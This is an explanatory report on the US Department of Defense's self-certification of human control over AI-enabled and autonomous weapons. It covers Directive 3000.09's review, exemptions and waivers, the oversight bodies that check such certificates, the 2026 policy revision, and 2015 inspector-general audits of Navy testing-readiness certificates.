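# How reliable is self-certification of human control over military AI? The audit record of the US Department of Defense

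## What self-certification is and who checks it

The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, buys and uses weapons that can find and attack targets with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). The department also writes the main American rules on how much control people must keep over those weapons, and its own officials attest that each weapon meets them. The central text is the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Certain autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, when a weapon becomes available for real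 operations. The approving officials and the members of the working group that advises them all work for the department.

An official signs a statement that commanders can exercise judgment over an AI-enabled weapon. People outside the department rarely see the test data or training records, and some of the weapons are secret. To judge whether the statement is credible, they can look at how similar statements held up when examined, and at who is in a position to examine them.

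Outsiders can occasionally check an assurance against a public text. In June 2026 a defense official defended the department's practice in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". In the field's usage, a human "in the loop" selects the targets. The directive defines weapons that select targets without an operator and sets out how the department approves them, so it does not require a human in the loop in that sense. The official may have meant only that people decide when and where to use a weapon, which would be closer to the text. Still, a reader without the directive at hand would have understood the statement as a stronger promise than the department has made.

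### Certification, waiver and false certification

Self-certification is an organisation's formal statement that it has met a requirement it is responsible for meeting. For example, Directive 3000.09 requires the military services to certify that operators have had the training they need to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

Suppose the Army is about to field a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until its software finds a target. In this example, Army rules require all 40 operators to first practise calling off an attack while the video link lags. A colonel signs a statement that all 40 have done so, which is a self-certification. Now suppose the simulator broke down in the second week, 15 operators never did the exercise, and the colonel relied on the enrolment list. The statement is then a false certification, meaning one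 that an official issues although the organisation has not met the requirement, whether through error, haste or intent.

The colonel could instead have reported the 15 untrained operators, and a general could have let the unit deploy anyway because the front needed it the next week. That decision would be a waiver, which excuses the unit from the requirement in this one case and acknowledges the gap. The operators would still be untrained, but their commander could keep them off difficult missions, and a committee in Congress could ask who let them deploy. After a false certification, neither the commander nor the committee would know there was a problem to address.

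Directive 3000.09 lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The requirement is useful, but it may give program offices a reason to sign an optimistic certificate instead of admitting a gap, since only admitting the gap triggers a report to Congress.

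### Two standards of human control

Whether a certificate of human control is false depends on what the standard requires, and two phrases are used for that standard. "Meaningful human control" comes from the international debate and means enough human involvement to understand, direct and stop a use of force, though it has no agreed legal definition. In November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross used the phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) when it warned states to act now to preserve such control. A UN arms conference in Geneva that month ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed to American and Russian opposition.

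Under the American standard, weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. According to a 2018 US government white paper, the appropriate level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon.

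The same attack can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a commander sends the hypothetical munition over a valley for half an hour after judging that only enemy vehicles are there. Its software selects a truck, and the munition destroys it. Her earlier judgment may be enough under the American standard. A supporter of meaningful human control could object that no person saw the truck before the munition hit it, and that nobody would have stopped the attack if the target had been a bus.

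A flexible standard makes sense because a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has no time to approve each shot, while a patrol watching a house may have hours. But flexibility makes auditing hard, because an auditor can't call a certificate false without a definite requirement that somebody has failed to meet. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguous wording of the directive's 2012 version instead of clarifying it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, likewise complains that neither phrase has an agreed definition. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, but NOTUS found no detail in the bill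 on what that judgment would look like.

The Department of Defense directive's narrower requirements are easier to audit than its requirement for human judgment. Trained operators must find the controls readily understandable, get clear feedback on the state of the system and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further input. An auditor can test these requirements, for example by counting how many trained soldiers manage to switch the weapon off. Failing one such test is good reason to doubt the certificate, though a weapon could pass them all and still leave people too little room for judgment.

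Some certificates of human control depend more on what operators do than on the weapon itself. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The Altius could be an autonomous weapon, but is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one through a mixture of design and standing procedure. To verify a human-control certificate for such a weapon, an inspector would have to check how operators use it in the field as well as examine the hardware.

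### The checking bodies

Five kinds of body can check whether a certificate is justified, and they differ in whom they answer to, what they can see and when they get involved.

| Body | Answers to | Can see | Usually arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Inspector General of the Department of Defense (DoD OIG) | The Secretary of Defense and Congress | Department records, including classified ones, within some legal limits | After the decision, sometimes while a program is running |
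| Audit agencies of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The leaders of their own service | That service's records | When service leaders ask, or under a yearly plan |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress | Records it requests under a legal right of access | At a committee's request or when a law requires it; yearly for major weapons |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | The Secretary of Defense and Congress | Test plans and results for programs under its oversight | Before full production |
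| Congressional defense committees | Their chamber and the voters | Reports and briefings from the department, and the findings of the other bodies | At any time, mostly around the yearly budget |

The inspector general's office, called DoW OIG since the department took its second name, is part of the department it audits. So are the service auditors, who are closest to the records but the least independent, because they work for the leaders whose programs they examine. GAO is outside the executive branch and has no stake in any weapon, but it depends on the department for documents. None of these auditors can order a program to stop. They publish or deliver findings and recommend changes, and the responsible officials then agree or disagree.

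DOT&E is different because it uses new test evidence as well as documents. It oversees operational tests, in which ordinary military users try a weapon under realistic conditions, rather than the engineering tests that developers run. Directive 3000.09 requires it to evaluate whether the autonomous weapons under its oversight have been tested rigorously enough. DOT&E also approves the operational test plans for major programs and for others on its oversight list. Weapons that aren't on the list must still undergo realistic testing, but the service that owns them runs the tests without DOT&E's approval of the plan.

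Only Congress can compel the department, by withholding money or changing the law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must notify the defense committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, with reasons, and report yearly through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It must also notify them of waivers. All of this information comes from the department, so the committees are relying on another self-report unless they send GAO or hold hearings. Individual members have fewer ways to get information. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth in June 2026 to ask what was being considered in a coming revision of the directive, and had received no answer when NOTUS published its article. President Donald Trump had ordered that revision within 90 days in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*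 (2026), issued on June 5. No new version was public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the one to check certificates against.

### What a check can do

A check can find a false statement, find it before the weapon is fielded, get it corrected, and deter others from making one, but it often does one of these without the others. Take the colonel's statement about the 40 operators. An auditor who compares it with the simulator log and discovers that 15 names are missing has found a false statement. If she does this two years after the munition reached the front, operators who had never practised calling off an attack have been using it in the meantime. To correct the problem, the Army has to train the 15 or withdraw them, but it may accept her recommendation and not act on it. The audit works as a deterrent only if it discourages the next colonel from signing on the basis of an enrolment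 list.

DoD OIG and GAO are well placed to find false statements, but they often find them late and depend on others to correct the problem. DOT&E has the best chance of catching a problem before fielding. Its testers might never see the colonel's signature, but they would notice if soldiers could not call off an attack. The committees have the strongest tools for correction, if they choose to use them.

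Deterrence is by far the hardest of the four to observe, because when it works, the colonel checks the log before signing, and that check doesn't appear in any audit report. It presumably depends on how likely discovery is and on what happens to the person who signed. Audits alone also cannot establish the rate of false certification, because auditors tend to go where they expect trouble or where a committee has sent them. The certificates they don't examine may be better or worse than the ones they do.

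### The case for self-certification

The department has a serious case for certifying its own weapons. Evaluators need to know the weapon, the tactics and the enemy to judge whether an operator can follow a targeting display while an enemy jams the signal, and most people with that knowledge work for the department or its contractors. Much of the evidence is also classified, so an outside licensing body would need cleared staff and secure test sites. It would probably recruit from the same small pool of experts.

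The deeper argument for self-certification is about responsibility. The Department of Defense's directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". So somebody has to weigh the danger of hitting the wrong people against the danger to soldiers who go without the weapon. A commander answers for both. An outside approver would be blamed for a wrong target but much less for a delay, and would be likely to refuse too often. The idea also has support outside the administration. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) presents separate assessments of Trump's memorandum by two former officials. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, writes that the right way to govern military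 AI is to keep humans responsible and accountable, and that experts from both parties have argued for this for years.

Outside approval would also take time. Some leaders in the department saw even the 2012 directive, an internal rule, as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade" against autonomous weapons, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. In his memorandum, Trump blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slow adoption of AI. The complaint is most pressing where the threat changes quickly, as with small attack drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quoted a spokesperson for the national counter-drone task force who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of such a threat. The following month, Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone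 guidance*, described a memo meant to reform the department's lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, which an additional outside approval would lengthen again.

Most of these points weigh much more against outside approval than against outside checking. An auditor who reads the training records after the colonel has signed causes no delay, and the inspector general's staff can work with classified material. The colonel also has a reason to want the munition in the field, and expertise does not remove that incentive. Vinh Nguyen, the other contributor to the Nguyen and Horowitz piece and former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, accepts leaving accountability with commanders and agency heads, but warns that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". Horowitz adds that such accountability works only if the people enforcing it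 respect institutional checks, and questions whether anyone trusts the present White House to do so. The accountability clause in the White House memorandum is also narrower than its title suggests. It makes commanders answerable for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but does not mention human judgment over the use of force.

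## The Pentagon's own review of autonomous weapons

At both stages of the senior review, the three approving officials have to ask how much control people have over the weapon. But Directive 3000.09 exempts several kinds of weapon from the review, and the organisation that owns a weapon decides whether an exemption applies.

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version of the directive in November 2012. Its aim, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, was to reduce failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that nobody intended to hit. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, replaced it in January 2023 with a longer text that added a flow chart and an advisory working group. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, although the Congressional Research Service notes that some news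 reports have claimed otherwise.

### Which weapons need the review

An autonomous weapon needs the senior review unless an exemption applies. The rule also covers weapons that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. A new version of an approved weapon needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. The Department of Defense directive exempts:

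- semi-autonomous weapons, if the owner does not intend them to work autonomously in any mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles by attacking equipment, when an enemy attack comes very fast or in overwhelming numbers;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment in order to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
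- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

An operator-supervised weapon is still an autonomous weapon, because it selects and attacks targets by itself, although the operator can step in to stop it. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, Hicks said in 2023 that the department had worked with such technology "for decades", and gave as examples Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Such weapons fit poorly with an official's assurance to NOTUS that a human is always in the loop, and the directive also exempts some of them from the senior review.

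The exemption for crewed ships and staffed bases is well justified because people there may die if the weapon needs human approval before firing. The exemption for unmanned vehicles is looser and harder to justify, since it doesn't require the attack to be fast or massive and there is no crew to protect. As armies send more drones and robot vehicles to the front, more weapons could qualify for this exemption as escorts.

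A weapon that qualifies for any of the exemptions does not need a decision by senior officials outside its program, but the rest of the directive still applies. Its design must allow appropriate levels of human judgment, lawyers must review it, and its owner must test it and certify the training of its operators.

### What the officials must find

Before formal development, the approval has to come from the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees the buying and upkeep of weapons, takes the place of the research under secretary. The officials have to verify these points:

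| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Equipment, doctrine and training have been shown in practice to allow it |
| Time and area of an attack | The design keeps attacks within the commander's intentions, or else the weapon stops or asks for input | No separate finding |
| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | Design and planned use take account of it | No separate finding |
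| Failures and tampering | The design minimizes them | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests assess the weapon under realistic conditions and have shown that it can be reprogrammed quickly |
| Operators | No separate finding | Training is adequate and in use, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
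| The department's AI ethics principles | Plans are in place to follow them | Use of the AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The best feature of the process is that the second approval requires a demonstration, whereas designs and plans are enough for the first. For the loitering munition in the earlier example, someone would have to show that operators had exercised judgment with the finished weapon, rather than just submit a training schedule.

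However, the second review does not require two important findings from the first, one on whether attacks will stay within the intended time and area and one on the risk to bystanders. Suppose the munition gets a larger battery after the first approval and can now circle for two hours instead of 30 minutes. The directive's general policy still requires enough testing to give confidence that attacks will stay within the intended time and area, but the three officials do not have to verify this separately before soldiers receive the weapon.

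The Department of Defense directive also does not state how many wrong attacks would be too many for a weapon to pass its tests. Officials verify that the tests assess the weapon's reliability to a standard that fits the possible consequences of a wrong attack. The under secretary for research oversees work on minimum thresholds. An auditor could establish that the tests took place and that the results were reported honestly, but would find it much harder to show that the weapon should have failed.

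The reviewers are senior, but they have a stake in the outcome. Two of the under secretaries are responsible for developing and buying the department's technology. The working group that supports them has no outside experts, though it includes representatives of the general counsel and DOT&E, who may well bring an independent view.

### Testing and the waiver

The testing rules apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route the owner takes. Engineers must verify that the hardware and software match the weapon's specification and validate that they suit its purpose. Developers and military users must then test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The tests must include repeated cyber testing and an analysis of unexpected behavior that emerges when the parts work together.

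For weapons with AI, testers must confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". The part of the department responsible for the weapon sets those requirements, so the test is only as strict as they are. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data.

Software changes after testing are a particular problem for AI because an update can alter what a weapon recognises as a target. The Congressional Research Service explains that a weapon would have to be tested again if its operating state changed, for example through machine learning. The Department of Defense directive is more conditional. DOT&E directs the extra testing of new operating states, and changes in how the weapon moves between states "may" require a new operational test of the whole system. The owner, in coordination with DOT&E and the research under secretary, has to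 provide the monitoring that would show when testing is needed. If the owner fails to notice that an update has changed the weapon's behavior, the testers may not hear of it.

Any of the four officials who take part in the two approvals can ask the Deputy Secretary for an urgent-need waiver. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or attach conditions to it. The waiver covers the approvals and the findings behind them, but the separate duties to test the weapon and train its operators still apply. However, an emergency that leaves no time for three signatures is unlikely to leave time for a full operational test, and the waiver removes the approval step at which senior officials would have asked about testing.

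### A loitering munition in the flow chart

Suppose the Army's loitering munition has two modes. In one, an operator marks a vehicle on a screen, and the munition follows and strikes it. In the other, the munition searches a valley and attacks any vehicle that its software identifies as an enemy tank. The flow chart consists of yes-or-no questions, and a yes to any question about an exemption sends the munition into the ordinary purchasing process.

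The directive makes the head of the owning service or agency responsible for submitting weapons for review. The first judgment presumably falls to the program office, the team that develops and buys the munition. Between the scope of the directive, the flow chart and the definitions, that office has to classify its own weapon at six points:

1. Whether the directive covers the product. The munition is armed, so it does. But if separate software at headquarters chooses which vehicles the munition should look for, the office could class that software as something other than a weapon system, and the directive would not apply to it.
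2. Whether the Army intends only semi-autonomous use. With the search mode in the plan, the answer is no. If the office deletes the mode from the manual but leaves it in the software, it could argue that the answer is yes.
3. Whether the purpose is defensive. If the munition will circle above a column of unmanned supply trucks and attack vehicles that threaten them, the office could claim the exemption for protecting unmanned vehicles, provided an operator can intervene.
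4. Whether the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic. An explosive warhead rules this out, though a version that carries a jammer could qualify.
5. Whether an earlier approval covers the munition. If the officials approved it for use against tanks, the office has to judge whether new software that also recognises trucks makes it substantially different.
6. Whether the planned use counts as fielding. The definition includes prototypes in operational use but leaves out tests, exercises and experiments. An office that sends 50 munitions to a unit near the front could call the deployment an experiment.

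The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on their owner's intentions, which are harder to check than whether a munition has a warhead. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, and a semi-autonomous one by what it "is intended" to do. A munition arguably fits both definitions if it can choose its own targets but the Army intends to use it only against targets an operator has marked. The Altius drone, as Just Security describes it, is a likely example.

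A test based purely on capability could leave the three officials reviewing drones that nobody plans to use unsupervised, because a software update might let many ordinary guided drones attack that way. The directive tries to make the owner's intention binding by forbidding commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval. An inspector would need records from the field to find out whether they obey.

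Even target selection leaves room for interpretation, because an operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single vehicle. Just Security complains that the department does not make clear how narrow such a group must be. But the directive's glossary expressly rules out a general class of targets or a particular model of tank, so the Army could not call the munition semi-autonomous merely because an operator had told it to attack tanks.

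Just Security also describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The glossary doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks across the area. If they may, software is deciding which tanks belonged to the group that a person selected. A program office could call that behavior semi-autonomous and an auditor could disagree, both in good faith.

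The Department of Defense directive offers some protection against convenient exemptions. Purchasing rules must require owners to document any conclusion that a weapon is exempt, and owners should do so before formal development and again before fielding. The working group will advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only if the owning organisation asks, and the directive does not require anyone outside that organisation to confirm the answer. Exemption documents are therefore a better starting point for an auditor than approvals, because a wrongly exempted weapon never reaches the three officials.

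### What the department has disclosed

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. This could be because the department had not tried to develop or field any weapon the review covers, or because program offices had classified every candidate as exempt. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the exemption documents.

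By the summer of 2023 the department was using the review process. That August a senior defense expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that "we have started" it and that officials were putting its rigor into practice, but indicated that the details were classified. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the office that receives requests for review, confirmed many ongoing conversations about different systems but declined to discuss particular weapons. In September a spokesperson also declined, without giving an explicit reason. None of the three named a weapon that officials had approved or rejected, or one that had received a waiver.

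Disclosure had not improved much by 2026. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. In June, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but noted that the department had not directly denied deploying them.

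Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who learns that a munition can select its own targets also learns that jamming its radio link may not stop it. The yearly number of weapons that the officials reviewed, refused or excused would reveal far less. The department disclosed such a number, zero, in 2019.

### What Congress has asked to be told

Congress built up the department's reporting duties through three successive defense authorization acts. Section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 requires notice of changes to the directive, section 1066 of the 2025 act requires the yearly reports, and section 1061 of the 2026 act requires notice of waivers. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the section 251 duty as a briefing, while the Congressional Research Service calls it a notification.

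AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the committees in writing within 30 days after issuing a waiver. The notice must explain the reasons, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The duty carries over to any successor to Directive 3000.09, so the department cannot avoid it by renumbering the document. The section also adds legal reviews to the yearly reports.

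Soldiers could use the munition in combat for a month before the committees heard of the waiver, although thirty days is quick by the standards of congressional oversight. The notice does not have to state which tests the weapon has passed or skipped, so members would have to ask.

A more serious gap is that some weapons never come up for review. Section 1061 covers waivers, and section 1066, as the Congressional Research Service summarises it, covers lethal autonomous weapons. If the program office classifies the munition as semi-autonomous, the Army needs no waiver and may see no reason to include it in the yearly report. An office that wants to avoid attention therefore has more reason to seek an exemption than a waiver.

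It's unclear whether the committees have received any of these documents. The Congressional Research Service's March 2026 primer describes the duties but doesn't cite a report or a notice. This is only weak evidence that the department didn't deliver them, since section 1061 doesn't require it to publish what it sends to the committees.

The 2026 act also ordered the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee's duties include proposing guardrails that keep appropriate human decision-making, in a report due by January 31, 2027. Its co-chairs are the Deputy Secretary, who grants waivers from the senior review, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who takes part in both approvals. The legal deadline for creating the committee was April 1, 2026, but according to Basumallik and colleagues, no public material showed by the end of June whether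 it existed.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

President Trump's deadline for the revision passed on September 3, 2026, and the revision is still unpublished. If the department has adopted a new text, section 251 requires it to tell the committees.

The White House memorandum does not mention the senior review, so it neither protects nor abolishes it. The new text has to fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could be a reason to widen the exemptions. But it must also fit a policy that AI systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the department has to review the text every year.

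The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is weaker than the 2023 directive's requirement that operator-supervised weapons let operators end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A munition might count as controllable under the memorandum if engineers fixed its software after it had destroyed the wrong truck. If the new directive adopted that definition for human control, an accurate certificate could still give little assurance.

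In the letter to Hegseth, dated June 12, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Such incidents could cause the United States to lose bases or overflight rights in allied countries, and adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause them. The senator asked Hegseth six questions and requested answers within two weeks. They covered safeguards for troops and civilians, briefings for allies, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new organisation for unmanned weapons, had staff working on civilian harm. Gallego did not ask how many weapons had gone through the senior review or how many had received waivers, which is the information outsiders most need to judge the process.

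The department is reorganising the people who would own and use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a new command for drones and other unmanned weapons is to begin operating by October 2027. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". The directive mostly makes the services responsible for developing weapons and submitting them for review, and tells the combatant commanders who fight with them to stay within the approved uses. If the new command did both jobs, one organisation would classify its own weapons and then check how its own forces used them. Special Operations Command already combines the two roles, but the new command would do so for far more autonomous weapons.

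*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, criticises the directive for a different reason. The paper supports rapid adoption of autonomous weapons, but argues that people still read the definition as if it covered only the drone or munition that delivers the force. Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike can also select and engage targets, and the paper calls for the new directive to cover it explicitly. This change would settle the munition's first classification question, because the office could no longer treat the targeting software as separate from the weapon.

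In February 2026, the department's policy also came up in a contract dispute with one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic. One subject was the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute bears on the senior review because it raises the question of whether a supplier should accept the department's own policy as sufficient assurance. A limit in a contract would bind the department even if it rewrote the directive or waived the review. The argument for the department is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. The White House memorandum, issued four months later, supports that view. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on, and to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies may grant exceptions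 to the contract rule, but for no more than a year each. The directive sets no such limit on waivers of the senior review.

### How good is the review?

Defenders of the 2023 directive see it as a workable process for weapons the department might need. Before the revision, Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. Advocates and experts later told Breaking Defense that the finished text was helpful because the flow chart and the working group clarified the requirements for developers without imposing major new limits on autonomous weapons.

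Human Rights Watch's complaint about ambiguous wording concerns the standard of human judgment, which the revision left as flexible as before. The revision did make the procedure clearer, which helps a program office that wants to comply but doesn't know how. It helps much less when an office would rather avoid the review, because the flow chart still depends on the office's own account of what it intends.

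Horowitz also told NOTUS that he is not very worried about the coming rewrite, because the military can be trusted to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. That is plausible, since soldiers have good reason to reject a munition that might hit them. But a reliable munition can still give people too little control over the use of force. It might find and destroy tanks exactly as designed, even though the commander would have called off the attack after seeing refugees on the road. Horowitz seems to accept that trust has limits, and suggested that Congress could write the human role in decisions about force into law.

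An audit of the review would help settle the disagreement. The directive applies to the inspector general's office but gives it no task in the review and no seat in the working group, though the office can still open an audit under its general powers. Neither the Congressional Research Service's primer nor DefenseScoop's reporting mentions an inspector general's audit of the senior review, but a classified one could exist. GAO examined ten of the department's AI projects in 2026, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), but GAO asked officials about a separate set of guidelines for responsible AI.

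## Certificates that a weapon is ready for testing or for joint use

Auditors have publicly checked two kinds of certificate that are more routine than the senior review. Navy officials sign the first to confirm that a new system is ready for operational testing. A joint test command issues the second to confirm that a system can exchange data with other forces' systems. The main audits, from 2003 and 2015, were not about AI, but they are relevant because the program offices involved also had to report on their own products while under pressure to field them.

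### How the Navy certifies readiness

The initial operational test comes before the decision on full-rate production, when the Navy commits to buying a system in quantity. Before the test, the program manager, who runs the team developing the system, holds a readiness review. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from the department's school for weapons buyers, describes this review as the formal approval process for deciding whether a system is ready for operational testing. The program manager then certifies the system together with the head of the buying command and a program executive officer, who oversees several programs.

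At the time of the 2015 audits, Navy rules set 20 criteria for this certificate. Those that the auditors discussed include:

- an approved test plan;
- earlier test results that meet the performance requirements, or a projection that the system will meet them;
- success in the preliminary tests that the plan demands;
- software mature and stable enough for the fleet;
- no uncorrected flight deficiencies;
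- a test article, including its software, that represents the version the Navy will buy;
- spare parts, repair parts and support equipment;
- enough operators to simulate normal conditions;
- test ranges, simulators, targets and funding;
- agreement from the joint test command that the system exchanges data well enough to enter the test;
- for software, a statement of what it can do, and for information technology, security documents.

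These criteria are more definite than "appropriate levels of human judgment", so an auditor can usually tell whether a program met them. The performance criterion is the most open to dispute, because a program manager can certify a system that has missed a requirement if its results are expected to improve.

Officials whose system falls short can ask for a waiver, which lets the test begin even though the system misses one of the criteria, or a deferral, which postpones testing of a particular requirement. Requests go to the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations (the Navy's top officer), and the office that sponsors the program has to agree. However, the staff told auditors that their "approval" meant only that the program manager had followed the process.

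### Nine programs

DoD OIG published three audits of these exceptions in 2015, one for each of three Navy buying commands. The last of them, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command and Overall Navy Needs to Improve* (2015), also summarised the results for all nine programs:

| Program | What the auditors found | Weakness in or after the operational test | Full-production decision |
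|---|---|---|---|
| P-8A patrol aircraft | 4 unmet criteria, 1 waiver requested | Threat detection, maneuvering, data exchange | January 2014 |
| Distributed Targeting System | 1 unmet criterion, no waiver requested | Reliability | April 2013 |
| E-2D radar aircraft | No evidence for 9 criteria in the review briefing | Radar detection | March 2013 |
| Identity Dominance System | 2 unmet criteria, no waiver requested; 23 requirements without a proper deferral | Speed of fingerprint matching | June 2013 |
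| Standard Missile-6 | Joint Chiefs not told in time of 3 deferrals | Range, launch availability and data exchange not demonstrated | July 2013 |
| Navy Multiband Terminal | 3 unmet criteria, 1 waiver requested; no evidence for 1 criterion in the briefing | Reliability and software, corrected before production | November 2012 |
| Tactical Mobile command centers | No evidence for 3 criteria in the briefing | None reported | December 2012 |
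| Digital Modular Radio | No evidence for 1 criterion in the briefing | None reported | May 2012 |
| Computer Network Defense | No evidence for 5 criteria in the briefing | None reported | November 2012 |

In four of the nine programs, managers failed to request waivers they needed. Six programs finished the operational test with unresolved deficiencies that affected their main missions. The auditors examined every Navy program that received a full-production decision between April 2012 and April 2014, rather than choosing ones that looked suspicious, so four in nine is about the closest the audit record comes to a rate of faulty certification. But the sample is small and comes from one service, and the office already knew of problems with the P-8A from a 2013 audit.

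The missing evidence in five briefings is a much weaker finding than the missing waivers. For the E-2D, auditors found support for all nine criteria in a separate set of charts from three weeks earlier. Staff of the four communications and network programs said they had given their executive officers the information in earlier meetings. These were failures of record-keeping, and the audits do not show that the certificates for the three programs at the bottom of the table were wrong.

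### Missing waivers

The P-8A, a patrol aircraft that the Navy bought mainly to hunt submarines, is the most expensive case. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Naval Air Systems Command Needs to Improve Management of Waiver Requests* (2015), its program manager requested a waiver for 28 reports of uncorrected flight deficiencies, but not for the criteria the aircraft missed on performance, spare parts and data exchange. At the readiness review in August 2012, the aircraft fell short on 12 critical technical parameters and 8 measures of effectiveness. A report more than a year later still listed four of the parameters and two of the measures as unmet. One of the remaining problems was that the aircraft could not detect frigates at 110 nautical miles.

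The program office disclosed part of this in its own checklist for the review, which marked the performance and spare-parts criteria as unmet. But it left out the formal request for waivers, so anyone who saw only the certificate would have assumed that the aircraft met the other 19 criteria. The certification was therefore false, although the auditors described it only as a failure to request waivers. By the time of the production decision, the program manager had accepted 13 aircraft, worth $2.6 billion, that could not fully perform their main missions.

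The Distributed Targeting System is a harder case to judge. It compares what a fighter's sensors detect on the ground with a database of reference images and produces coordinates for an attack. The Navy required an average of 130 flight hours between serious failures. By the readiness review, the program office had measured 116.9 hours and expected further improvement, which the criterion allowed it to count. The Navy later pointed out that the system had reached 130 hours 28 days after the review. But the operational testers then measured only 90.7 hours, and warned that an unreliable system could force crews to abort missions. The certificate relied on a forecast that was reasonable at the time but proved too optimistic. A human-control certificate could easily rely on a similar forecast, for example that operators will learn to handle a confusing display by the time their unit deploys.

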